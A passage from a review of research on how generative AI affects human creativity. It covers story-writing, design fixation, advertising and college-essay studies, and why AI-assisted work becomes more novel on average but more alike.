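Less creative writers gained the most. Before the task, participants listed ten words as different in meaning as possible, and the researchers measured creativity by the distances between the words' embeddings. For the lowest scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7%, usefulness by 11.5% and ratings of how well written the story was by up to 26.6%. This brought them up to about the level of the highest scorers, whose stories did relatively well anyway and for whom the ideas made little difference. High and low scorers asked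 for ideas equally often, so how much they used the tool doesn't explain why their gains differed. These figures are estimates from a line fitted through all the writers' scores, and choosing ten unrelated words is a different skill from telling a story.

Writers with access to AI rated their own stories no higher for novelty or usefulness than writers without it did. When evaluators later learned which writers had received ideas from AI, they reduced those writers' claim to ownership of their stories by at least a quarter.

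The anchoring prediction also held. Doshi and Hauser compared each assisted story with the first idea its writer had received, and each unassisted story with a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. The assisted stories were about 5% closer to the AI idea. They were also closer to one another, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range that the unassisted stories covered. Writers who could ask for five ideas stayed almost as close to the first one as writers who could ask for only one. The first idea may have had a lasting influence, or GPT-4's five ideas may just have resembled each other.

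### A very small replication

Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Epitome*, repeated the experiment in Chinese to demonstrate a new online platform for research on people and AI. They kept the three groups, the story topics and the evaluation criteria. Novelty rose by 10% to 12% and usefulness by 11%, with the largest gains among less creative writers, and the stories became 9% to 11% more similar. These changes are all in the same direction as in the original, and the increases in novelty and usefulness are somewhat larger. The increase in similarity is about the same if Qu and colleagues also expressed it as a share of the range, and much larger if they didn't.

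However, only 31 writers took part, or about ten per group. An experiment that small is likely to detect only differences of around 1.3 standard deviations or more, several times the average gain in the meta-analyses, so chance alone may explain the larger percentages. The two teams also disagree about the effect of offering more ideas. Qu and colleagues report that one suggestion improved quality while five reduced diversity, and conclude that more AI help brings diminishing returns. In the original, five ideas increased usefulness more than one did and led to slightly less similarity. The replication therefore adds only weak support for the original result.

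### What writers ask for and what they keep

In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people, mostly economics students in Venice, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make something with their thoughts alone. The researchers randomly gave some of them a chatbot, which the paper calls ChatGPT-4.2, let them write their own prompts, and recorded every exchange. Four outside readers, who didn't know about the AI, scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

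People who used the chatbot scored higher than the control group, but those who had access and never sent a query did not. Among users, scores rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. As in the short-story experiment, AI seemed to even out differences in ability. Scores on the ten-word test were related to the ratings of texts written without AI, but not to the ratings of texts written by people who had the chatbot.

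Atzori and colleagues also used the logs to separate the effect of asking the chatbot for an idea from the effect of using its text. People who asked for an idea wrote texts that overlapped more with the chatbot's replies, and this overlap accounted for nearly all of the benefit of asking. The researchers conclude that AI ideas help mainly because people go on to rely on the AI while they write.

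This conclusion is less certain than the overall gain. The researchers randomized who had the chatbot, but participants decided how many queries to send and how much text to keep. People who send eight queries may be more conscientious than people who send two, for example, and might have written better texts anyway. The overlap measure is also ambiguous. Someone who adopts an AI's idea for a flying library will probably use some of the same words to describe it, so a high overlap can mean that the writer kept the AI's prose, its idea or both.

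### How a prompt can lead back to the example

A prompt can narrow a person's search for ideas before the AI has produced anything. In 2023, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch by hand as many avatars as they could for a kind, loving, caring and intelligent chatbot. The brief included an example, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers planned to look for in the sketches. Twenty participants had no other help, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use the image generator Midjourney V4, then Midjourney's default model.

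Two raters counted how many of the robot's features each sketch repeated, and the fixation score is that count divided by 14. Converting the estimates from the researchers' statistical model back to counts, a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 features for people with no tool, 4.6 for people with image search and 4.9 for people with Midjourney.

According to the model, people with Midjourney almost certainly copied more of the example than people with no tool. It is much less certain that Midjourney was worse than image search. The estimated effects on the model's scale are 0.32 for Midjourney and 0.27 for image search, each with a margin of about 0.2. Browsing for pictures with either tool seems to have drawn people back to the example. *FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that AI image generators cause more fixation than traditional sources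 of inspiration.

The experiment's other results are weaker. People with Midjourney made about a fifth fewer sketches than people without a tool, but the estimate ranges from half as many to a third more. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for sketching time, so it probably came from time spent on prompts and images. To measure variety, raters sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types and counted how many types each person had drawn. Variety was about a quarter lower with Midjourney, but this estimate is also very uncertain. Originality, the share of other participants who had not drawn the same type of avatar, was only slightly lower with Midjourney, at about 0.83 compared with 0.86.

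The prompts help explain the fixation. Participants wrote 117 prompts, averaging three or four words, and two-thirds contained words from the brief or terms related to robots. Some participants said they had felt stuck and simply taken words from the brief. Of the 468 images Midjourney produced, 44% showed humanoid robots similar to the example. The more of the example's features appeared in the latest set of images, the more tended to appear in the next sketch, with a correlation of 0.56. One participant said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit". The correlation doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, since a person already thinking of robots will both ask for them and draw them.

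Getting away from the example didn't always help. One participant typed "goddess", received pictures of women, and drew three similar women's faces. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement, because the person copies the AI's images instead of the example. The fixation score doesn't capture this, since the faces share few features with the example robot. Another participant used the tool more as its makers might hope, starting with prompts such as "dragon", moving on to a robot that looked like Einstein, and then dropping both ideas for an abstract design unlike anything in the brief.

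The level of detail in the images may have made copying more likely. Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs. fixation* that chatbots which immediately return a finished picture can lead users to settle too early. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest that tools show rough, partial or blurred images instead, since earlier research found that incomplete examples cause less fixation, but they did not test this. Choi and colleagues focused on the prompt. Their system creates simulated audience members with their own life stories and tastes, each of whom produces a different picture from the designer's brief. In interviews, 16 creative professionals suggested that this helped them find unexpected directions and overcome fixation, but the study had no comparison group to confirm it.

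### Posters and the opposite result

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports two larger experiments that seem to contradict the fixation study. In the first, 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county in China, some using the image generator Stable Diffusion. In the second, 120 professional designers made an advertisement for a local farm product, some using the newer Midjourney V6.1. The researchers split the work into two stages, developing ideas and producing the final design, and randomly gave each person AI in one stage, both or neither. Three design professionals rated novelty, relevance and complexity on seven-point scales after each stage.

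AI helped everyone at the idea stage, raising the novelty of students' early designs by about 0.8 to 1.3 points and that of professionals' by about 2.7. Professionals with AI also tried 3.7 ideas on average, compared with 1.9 without it, though most people took only one into the next stage. In the production stage, AI still made the work of non-design students more novel, but it brought design students and professionals no significant gain and added roughly 12 to 15 minutes to their work. The researchers say this is because the AI's way of producing an image disrupts experts' settled routines.

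The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted features copied from one example. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* concludes that AI reduced fixation, but its evidence is novelty ratings and the number of ideas tried, not how closely people followed the AI's images. A designer who copied a striking AI image almost unchanged would score high for novelty but also be a clear case of fixation displacement. The tasks also differed, since the avatar designers had to redraw by hand whatever they liked, while the poster designers could include the AI's image in their work.

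### More creative advertisements that are no more useful

In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people at the University of Washington to design social media advertisements for the new website of a real client, a research group. Most participants were under 30, and all had some experience of graphic design. Each worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT and its image generator DALL-E 3, and for another 25 minutes without AI, using familiar programs such as Photoshop, Figma or Canva. The researchers varied which session came first because practice could have affected the comparison.

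The participants produced 105 usable designs, 53 of them with AI. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, rated every design, and 155 online volunteers rated ten each. Neither group knew which designs involved AI. Clients judged usefulness by predicting how well an advertisement would perform in a campaign, while volunteers judged it by whether they would click on the advertisement.

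| Estimated effect of AI | Clients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Weird | 1.30 | 0.66 |
| Visually appealing | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.45 |
| Useful | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Represents the organization well | −0.19 (not significant) | Not asked |

The usefulness result isn't significant, but the experiment was large enough to rule out a gain anywhere near the size of the gain in creativity. The margins of error around the two estimates for usefulness are about 0.3 and 0.2.

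The clients' comments suggest why. They praised the bright colors and eye-catching compositions of the AI-assisted designs, but found several of them "too busy", with too many elements and text that was hard to read. An advertisement has to get its message across in a second or two, and the details that made these designs stand out sometimes obscured it. A better image generator might fix the lettering, but avoiding crowding takes judgment about what to leave out. When asked to name their best advertisement, 17 designers chose one they had made with AI and 19 chose one they had made without it.

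Fu and colleagues describe this result as a decoupling of novelty and usefulness, the two parts of the standard definition of creativity. When the two don't rise together, an experiment's conclusion depends on which one it measures. Measuring only how creative people found the advertisements would have shown a clear success, while measuring only clicks would have shown no effect. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference. The results also suggest that people who rate a design as "creative" are thinking mostly of novelty.

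AI suggestions can increase both novelty and usefulness. Both rose in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, and with five ideas usefulness rose more. In the poster experiments, professionals who had AI only while developing ideas gained more on novelty, finishing about 1.6 points ahead on novelty and 1.0 point ahead on relevance when the estimates for the two stages are added. The studies disagree partly because the researchers defined usefulness differently. A story scores well if it suits young readers and could become a book, which is close to being a competent, conventional story, while an advertisement scores well only if someone would act on it.

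### Music and video

Most of the evidence is about text, followed by still images. There is much less on music, and it is less favorable to AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *As AI-Generated Music Advances, Humans Still Lead in Creativity, CMU Research Finds* reports that AI-assisted music was slower, contained fewer notes and struck listeners as less creative, the opposite of the short-story result.

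Other music research doesn't measure quality. *Novice Users' Evaluation of Two Multi-track Music Machines for AI-Assisted Music Composition* (2026) had 98 beginners try two composition tools and assessed usability, user experience and acceptance. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) followed novices from their first ideas to songs released on Spotify. AI gave them ideas quickly but cut short the usual preparation, and choosing among its many outputs became a hard part of the work. They often combined pieces of different outputs into one song. This was a case study without a control group, so it can't show whether AI made the songs better. Controlled experiments on video are even harder to find, so any claim that AI improves creative work in general rests mainly on studies of short texts and single images.

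### Polish or originality

AI tools produce fluent sentences and finished-looking pictures, and raters may mistake this polish for originality. Doshi and Hauser write that AI "professionalizes" the stories. Among the least creative writers, ratings of writing quality rose more than twice as much as ratings of novelty. The same readers gave both ratings, so polished prose could have made the plot seem more original than it was.

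But polish alone doesn't seem to explain the higher ratings. Readers didn't rate the assisted stories higher on everything, since they found them no funnier than the others. They also noticed more surprising twists, which are part of the plot rather than the style. In the advertising experiment, clients rated the AI-assisted designs as much more creative but not significantly more attractive.

The poster experiments suggest the opposite. After the idea stage, raters were probably comparing detailed AI images with rough sketches, and AI nearly doubled the students' complexity scores. Professionals who used AI only for ideas led in novelty by 2.7 points at that stage, but by about 1.6 once everyone had produced a finished design. Some of their early lead may therefore have come from how finished the AI images looked, though designers who started with a high score also had less room to improve.

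Expert judges with specific criteria may be harder to impress. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which professional writers applied a set of creativity tests to short stories. Stories by language models passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as stories by successful authors. The models wrote without human help, newer models have since replaced them, and the human authors were much stronger writers than amateurs recruited online. The result is compatible with the gains for ordinary writers, but it shows that fluent prose isn't enough to satisfy professionals.

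A direct test would separate the idea from the way it is written. Domanti and colleagues did this for the Alternate Uses Task by cutting each answer down to its core idea. Researchers could do the same with stories by summarizing each plot in the same plain style. One group of readers would rate the summaries and another would rate the full texts. If AI-assisted stories scored higher for novelty only in the full texts, the gain would come from the prose.

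## Why assisted work becomes more alike

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the assisted stories were closer to GPT-4's ideas and to one another. The usual explanation is that developers train language models on overlapping data and tune them toward answers that people like, so different models tend to produce the same ideas. People who ask for help with similar tasks then receive similar suggestions and keep some of them. Their work can become more alike even if nobody copies a whole answer and each person's work gets better.

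### Where the shared ideas come from

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next, based on patterns in the text it learned from. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of how closely AI models match people's legal judgments, lists reasons models from different companies might give similar answers. Developers use many of the same web pages, such as those in the public archive Common Crawl. They also train their models for the same goal, predicting the next word, and then adjust them by similar methods.

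Tuning, a later adjustment to a model, teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. According to *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026), tuning makes answers more alike because human evaluators prefer typical answers to unusual ones.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested how much tuning contributes to this similarity. They took a small Llama 3.1 model that had not been trained to follow instructions and tuned it on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors dealt with the five topics they planned to test, which included time and nostalgia. The tuned model still tended to use one particular image for four of the five topics, which suggests that it had picked up these tendencies in its original training.

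The researchers then tried to change the model's preferences. After they added one example to the tuning data that compared time to a sandwich, the model still most often compared time to a river, in 48% of its answers. When they added one example of the image that the model already used most for a topic, that image's share reached between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. This slightly overstates the result, because the model did learn the sandwich comparison once the tuning data contained five to seven copies of the example.

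Commercial models also often compare time to a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers, so this is an extreme case.

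### Twenty-two models and 102 people

If people's work became similar only because they all used ChatGPT, they could avoid the problem by using different chatbots. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. They used the Alternate Uses Task, the ten-word test that Doshi and Hauser used, and Forward Flow, in which participants start from a word such as *candle* and keep writing the next word that comes to mind.

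Models from the same company may resemble each other, so Wenger and Kenett's main comparison used seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. For each test, they measured the embedding distance between participants' full sets of answers.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
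| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The models' answers were much more alike than people's on every test. Individually, their answers were about as original as people's, scoring slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. A user who saw only one model's answers would therefore have no reason to suspect that other models gave similar ones.

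Some of the gap on the Alternate Uses Task came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, the gap halved, with average distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The instructions may also have mattered, because people had to list "creative uses" for an object, while the models were asked only for uses.

Asking the models for creativity helped. In one version, the researchers told them to be as novel and bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score. The average distance rose to 0.576, which closed about two-fifths of the gap. But the distance also rose, to 0.492, when the researchers told the models to be bland and unoriginal, so part of the improvement may have come from simply changing the instructions. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' solutions stayed close together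 and leaned heavily toward digital technology.

Newer models don't seem to differ more from one another. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, matching each with models that other companies released around the same time. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance between models' responses fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The larger decline may partly reflect the format of the responses, because the researchers treated each model's whole list of uses as one text and did not test whether list length mattered.

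### Why more randomness doesn't solve the problem

Developers can make a model's output more random by raising a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible next word a probability. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them all to add up to 1. Suppose a model is completing the phrase "time is a" and gives *river* a probability of 0.90, *thief* 0.09 and *lawnmower* 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the model still chooses *river* most of the time but chooses the other words more often than before.

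*Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test in which Wenger and Kenett raised the models' temperature. The answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish that no longer met the requirements of the task.

This is probably because temperature applies to every word, not just those that carry the idea. A writer who wants a fresh metaphor needs an unusual noun in one place and ordinary grammar everywhere else. If each word has a 5% chance of being senseless at a high temperature, only about 36% of 20-word sentences will have no senseless words (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

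### From 63 ideas to 45

To see how a shared source of ideas affects a group, suppose a problem has 100 possible solutions and 100 people each propose one. Without AI, they choose independently, and each solution is equally likely. Some people will choose the same solution by chance, so the group won't come up with all 100.

To find the expected number of different ideas, let *p* be the probability that one person proposes a particular idea and *n* the number of people. The probability that one person misses the idea is 1 − p, and the probability that everyone misses it is (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one person therefore proposes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the ideas gives the expected number:

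Expected number of different ideas = Σ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Without AI, p is 0.01 for every idea:

100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 63.4

Now suppose everyone consults an AI that has ten favorite ideas. Each person has an even chance of taking one of those ten, and otherwise chooses from all 100 as before. The probability is now 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055 for each favorite and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for each of the other 90:

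10 × (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰) + 90 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) ≈ 45.4

The group has lost 18 ideas, although half of its members ignored the AI. It would take about 180 people with AI to match the range of ideas from 100 people without it. Using several different chatbots wouldn't help if they all suggested the same ten ideas most often.

Each person can still gain from using AI. If raters give the AI's favorites a 7 out of 10 and every other idea a 5, the average score is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2 without AI and 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5.2 = 6.1 with it. A person who stops using AI while everyone else continues roughly doubles their chance of proposing something nobody else has, from 28% to 55%, but lowers their expected score by 0.9 points. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article co-written by Doshi and Hauser in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes this as a social dilemma. The group would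 benefit if some members worked without AI, but each member does better by using it.

People often come up with the same ideas without AI, and many will suggest using a book as a doorstop, so AI reduces variety only if its suggestions are more concentrated than the ideas people would have had on their own. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev found evidence of such concentration in 2,200 essays. Each additional essay by a person added more new ideas to the pool than each additional essay by GPT-4.

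### What people keep from a chatbot

The example assumes that users adopt the AI's most common suggestions fairly often. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) studied how people used a chatbot's suggestions. It compared ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with instructions such as "Turn it upside down".

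The researchers recruited 36 people and analyzed the ideas of the 33 who followed directions. Each person used ChatGPT for two tasks and the cards for two others, with eight minutes per task. Participants suggested ways to make a stuffed toy or a jigsaw puzzle more interesting, and imagined what would happen if, for example, gravity became very weak.

Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards. An idea's distance from the mean of everyone's ideas averaged 0.24 with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards, a difference of about half a standard deviation. But each person's own ideas were about equally varied with both tools, and people covered more categories with ChatGPT (8.6 compared with 6.8).

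Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave similar ideas to different people, and did not cause each person to get stuck on one idea. This differs from the fixation that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found, in which individual designers stayed close to an example. Users can notice when their own list is repetitive and ask for something else, but they can't see that strangers have received much the same list.

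The way people used ChatGPT helps explain the overlap. Of the 36 participants, 31 pasted the wording of the task into the chatbot, which meant that many asked it nearly the same question. About two-thirds had first written down some ideas of their own. Only one person copied an entire answer unchanged, while most others selected, edited or added to what they received. Partial borrowing was apparently enough to make the group's ideas more alike.

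The researchers had thought the cards might reduce variety even more than ChatGPT, because two people can also draw the same card. This didn't happen, and they suggest the reason is that a card needs interpretation, while ChatGPT's suggestions are already complete ideas. A person has to work out what "Turn it upside down" could mean for a jigsaw puzzle, and different people will reach different answers.

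The experiment is too small to be conclusive. The difference between the groups' ideas was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and nobody worked without a tool. The researchers also counted ideas that no other participant had suggested, and found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the cards.

### Nine Build-a-Breeze Castles

Most of the gains for laypeople in Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis came from Lee and Chung's ChatGPT experiments (2024), which also provide one of the clearest examples of lost variety. Lee and Chung randomly assigned people to work with or without ChatGPT on creative tasks such as thinking of gifts, designing toys from everyday objects and finding new uses for household items. Each participant submitted one idea, and outside raters scored it for originality and for how practical and useful it was. Ideas from people with ChatGPT scored higher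 on average than those from people who used web searches or had no help.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalyzed these ideas as a pool. The ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. With only five experiments, the 45 comparisons aren't independent findings, but chance alone would very rarely produce such a consistent result.

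The most striking task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people using ChatGPT, 94% overlapped with others, while the ideas from people without it were all different. Nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". They probably took the name from the chatbot along with the idea.

Both analyses of the data can be right, because nine castle ideas can each score well and still give a toy company only one new product to consider. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the overlap isn't surprising because the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution". The participants were in effect drawing from the ideas one chatbot produces most often, much as in the invented example.

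*Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (Axios, 2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's.

### College application essays

Applicants to US universities have more reason to be distinctive than people brainstorming about a brick and a fan, since they write personal statements to show admissions officers who they are. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared statements by 372,793 applicants before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The statements came from four universities, and the researchers treated each university as a separate natural experiment.

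After ChatGPT's release, the vocabulary in applicants' essays became more varied, but the sentences within an essay became more similar in meaning, and so did the essays of different applicants. The researchers had predicted these opposite effects on words and ideas.

Both of these changes can appear in the same writing. Suppose one applicant writes that tending tomatoes taught her perseverance, and another that restoring a motorcycle instilled patience in him. The two sentences share almost no words, yet both say that a hobby built the writer's character. They would score as different on a measure of word variety, but could score as much closer on a measure of meaning.

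Raters judged the essays from after ChatGPT's release to be more creative. The study's analysis suggests that the more varied vocabulary raised the ratings by more than the loss of varied ideas lowered them. This was true of both human and AI raters, even when they considered many essays together. The result is some evidence that raters mistake polish for originality, although this kind of analysis can't prove that the wording caused the higher ratings.

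*Impersonal Statements*, an early version of the study, first reported the pattern for 83,160 applicants, and it held as the researchers added data. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) describes a separate review of tens of thousands of essays at a selective college, which also found more uniform language after 2022. These findings are compatible with the more varied vocabulary in Moon and colleagues' data, because an essay can use a wide range of words and still resemble other essays in its phrasing.

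Comparing earlier and later essays can't by itself show that ChatGPT caused the change. The researchers did not control who used AI, the applicants in later years were different people, and other things changed too. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but still allowed applicants to write about how race had affected their lives. This gave some applicants a new reason to write about their background, and Moon and colleagues found the strongest changes among minority applicants. But many applicants presumably didn't use AI, so the average change may be smaller than the change AI made to the essays of those who did.

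Moon and colleagues added three controlled experiments to test whether AI causes this pattern. They found that AI use produced the same combination of more varied words and more similar ideas, including among applicants from the original data. The experiments also suggest an explanation. More varied words usually go with more varied ideas when people write without AI, but this link is weaker or even reversed in AI writing. A reader who treats rich vocabulary as a sign of original thinking would therefore misjudge AI-assisted work.

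These experiments make AI a much more plausible cause of the change in real applications, but they don't show how much of it AI caused. Answering that would require knowing which applicants used AI and what they would have written without it.

### Dependence on the similarity measure

Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different models often converge on the same concepts and sometimes the same phrases. They named this the "Artificial Hivemind", according to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*. Schaeffer and colleagues object that two texts that answer the same question in the same format can have high embedding similarity scores even if their ideas differ.

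Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 between two answers to the same prompt as a sign of convergence. They compared these pairs with answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the comparison should use answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but less than the original comparison suggested. Jiang's team also collected no answers from people, so their data can't show whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

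Wenger and Kenett's comparison avoids part of this problem because the models and the people did the same tests. The gap halved for one-word answers, which shows that format matters, but a difference of 1.1 standard deviations remained. Other evidence doesn't depend on embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model identify the image in each metaphor, and finding nine toys with the same name requires only counting.

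The objection is stronger when the differences are small. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the embeddings showed a loss of variety, but a count of unique ideas did not. The choice of measure may also be one reason de Rooij and Biskjaer's average effect is much smaller than Holzner and colleagues'.

### Short tasks and identical questions

Most experiments give everyone the same question and a few minutes to answer it. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers couldn't change the prompt that the software sent to GPT-4. Someone who spends a year on a novel brings their own material, asks the AI about particular scenes and may discard most of its answers, so the finished book might show much less of the AI's influence.

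Letting people write their own prompts doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the effect. Anderson and colleagues let participants ask ChatGPT whatever they liked. Those who used more prompts, or more inventive ones, did not produce noticeably more unusual ideas, though with 33 people the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. The college essays suggest that the effect isn't limited to rushed work, since applicants can spend weeks on them and write about their own lives.

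The identical questions probably contribute more to the similarity than the short time does. College applicants also respond to a small set of common questions. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more homogenization when people generated ideas for a defined problem, and two people who ask a chatbot about unrelated problems are unlikely to receive the same idea. The findings therefore apply most directly to contests, applications and brainstorming sessions. They are weaker evidence about how similar novels or films will become, because novelists and filmmakers rarely start from the same brief.

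### Convergence on better ideas

Less variety can be good when one solution to an engineering problem is clearly the best and more people find it. In the invented example, each of the ten ideas the AI tends to suggest has a 99.7% chance of coming up in the group, compared with 63% without AI. For each of the other 90 ideas, the chance falls from 63% to 39%. AI therefore makes the group less likely to find the best idea unless it is one of those ten.

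In an experiment on waste and sustainability, participants proposed solutions such as interlocking bricks made of foundry dust and waste plastic. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that one person working with AI often outscored a crowd of people without it on overall quality, strategic viability, and financial and environmental value. But the crowd's ideas were more novel, and most of the unusual ideas came from people working without AI.

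AI suggestions can also become common for reasons unrelated to quality. A model uses the river as a metaphor for time more often than any other because of patterns in its training, not because it is the best metaphor. If Moon and colleagues are right about why raters preferred the later college essays, those essays had converged on more ordinary ideas in richer language.

In some kinds of work, an idea is less valuable when other people use it too. A birthday present is no worse because a stranger gave the same one to someone else, but admissions essays are supposed to set applicants apart. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) warns that colleges may learn less from these essays as they become more alike. An applicant can therefore write a better essay with AI than they would have alone and still be harder to distinguish from other applicants.

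## Which division of work keeps the gains

In most of the experiments so far, AI supplied ideas or finished text, and people's work became better on average but more alike. Researchers have also compared five other arrangements that leave more of the decisions to the person, though they often use different names for them.

| Arrangement | Who sets the direction | What the person still has to do |
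|---|---|---|
| AI writes a draft | Mostly the AI | Judge the draft and edit it |
| AI supplies ideas | The AI, though the person chooses among its ideas | Pick an idea and develop it |
| AI asks questions | The person | Think of answers and work them into the piece |
| AI comments | The person | Write a full draft, weigh the comments and revise |
| AI refines the person's idea | The person at first, then possibly the AI | Come up with the idea and check the result |

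These labels can hide large differences. For example, two experiments could both be called refinement. In one, the AI expanded an idea of no more than ten words, so it determined nearly everything in the result. In the other, it explained a metaphor that the writer had already finished, but couldn't change the metaphor itself.

### Ghostwriters and sounding boards

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write ads with and without an LLM. The LLM served either as a ghostwriter, taking the main role in writing the text, or as a sounding board, giving feedback on text the person had written. They measured quality by how many clicks the ads drew on major social media platforms.

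Feedback improved the non-experts' advertisements. Ghostwriting brought no significant benefit, and it made the experts' advertisements worse.

Chen and Chan analyzed the texts to find out why. Ghostwriting anchored people to the LLM's draft, which lowered quality. Experts probably had more to lose, because they could have written something better. Feedback brought the non-experts' copy closer in meaning to the experts' copy, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Kalman and Wan (2026), in *Harnessing Abundance*, a conceptual paper on why results about AI and creativity conflict, add that ghostwritten advertisements were also more similar to one another.

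Clicks are stronger evidence than ratings in one respect, because they show what people did rather than what they said they would do. But a misleading advertisement can also attract clicks. The difference between experts and non-experts is less certain than the effect of the tool, because nobody can assign expertise at random and the groups may have differed in other ways. The paper appeared in December 2024, so the LLM was at least two years older than current ones, and ghostwriting by a better model might not harm experts' work. The finding that ghostwriting harms experts' work rests on this one study. Evidence from workplaces, where expertise also matters, comes from different tasks.

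### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

Maier and colleagues found that AI rewriting can raise quality, at least when it starts from a person's idea. They randomly assigned 486 adults in the United Kingdom to one of five conditions and asked them for a new use for a car feature. Everyone in the three specially designed AI conditions first thought of an idea alone. GPT-4.1 then helped in one of these ways:

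- Rewriting: the person entered an idea of up to ten words, and the AI turned it into a more original and useful one. The person could edit the result.
- Suggestions: the AI offered three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop the chosen one. The person did the rewriting.
- Questions: the AI gave facts about the car feature and an analogy from another field to help the person think of alternatives. It then asked questions about the alternative the person had chosen.

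A fourth group had an ordinary chat window with no special instructions, and a fifth worked without AI. The researchers repeated the experiment with 640 people, who proposed products costing less than £40 for university students. This time, 320 students rated the ideas.

The table gives the gain in quality over the group without AI in standard deviations. The other figures come from the car experiment.

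| Kind of help | Quality gain, car features | Quality gain, student products | Diversity | Ownership (1 to 7) | Mental workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Questions | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
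| No AI | – | – | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only rewriting and questions improved quality, and they did so in both experiments. The difference between them was small enough to be due to chance in the car experiment, and they were practically equal in the product experiment. But the ideas that AI rewrote were more alike than those from people who had answered questions, by 0.76 standard deviations in the car experiment and 0.39 in the product experiment. This is one of the few findings about the division of work that researchers have repeated with a different task and different raters.

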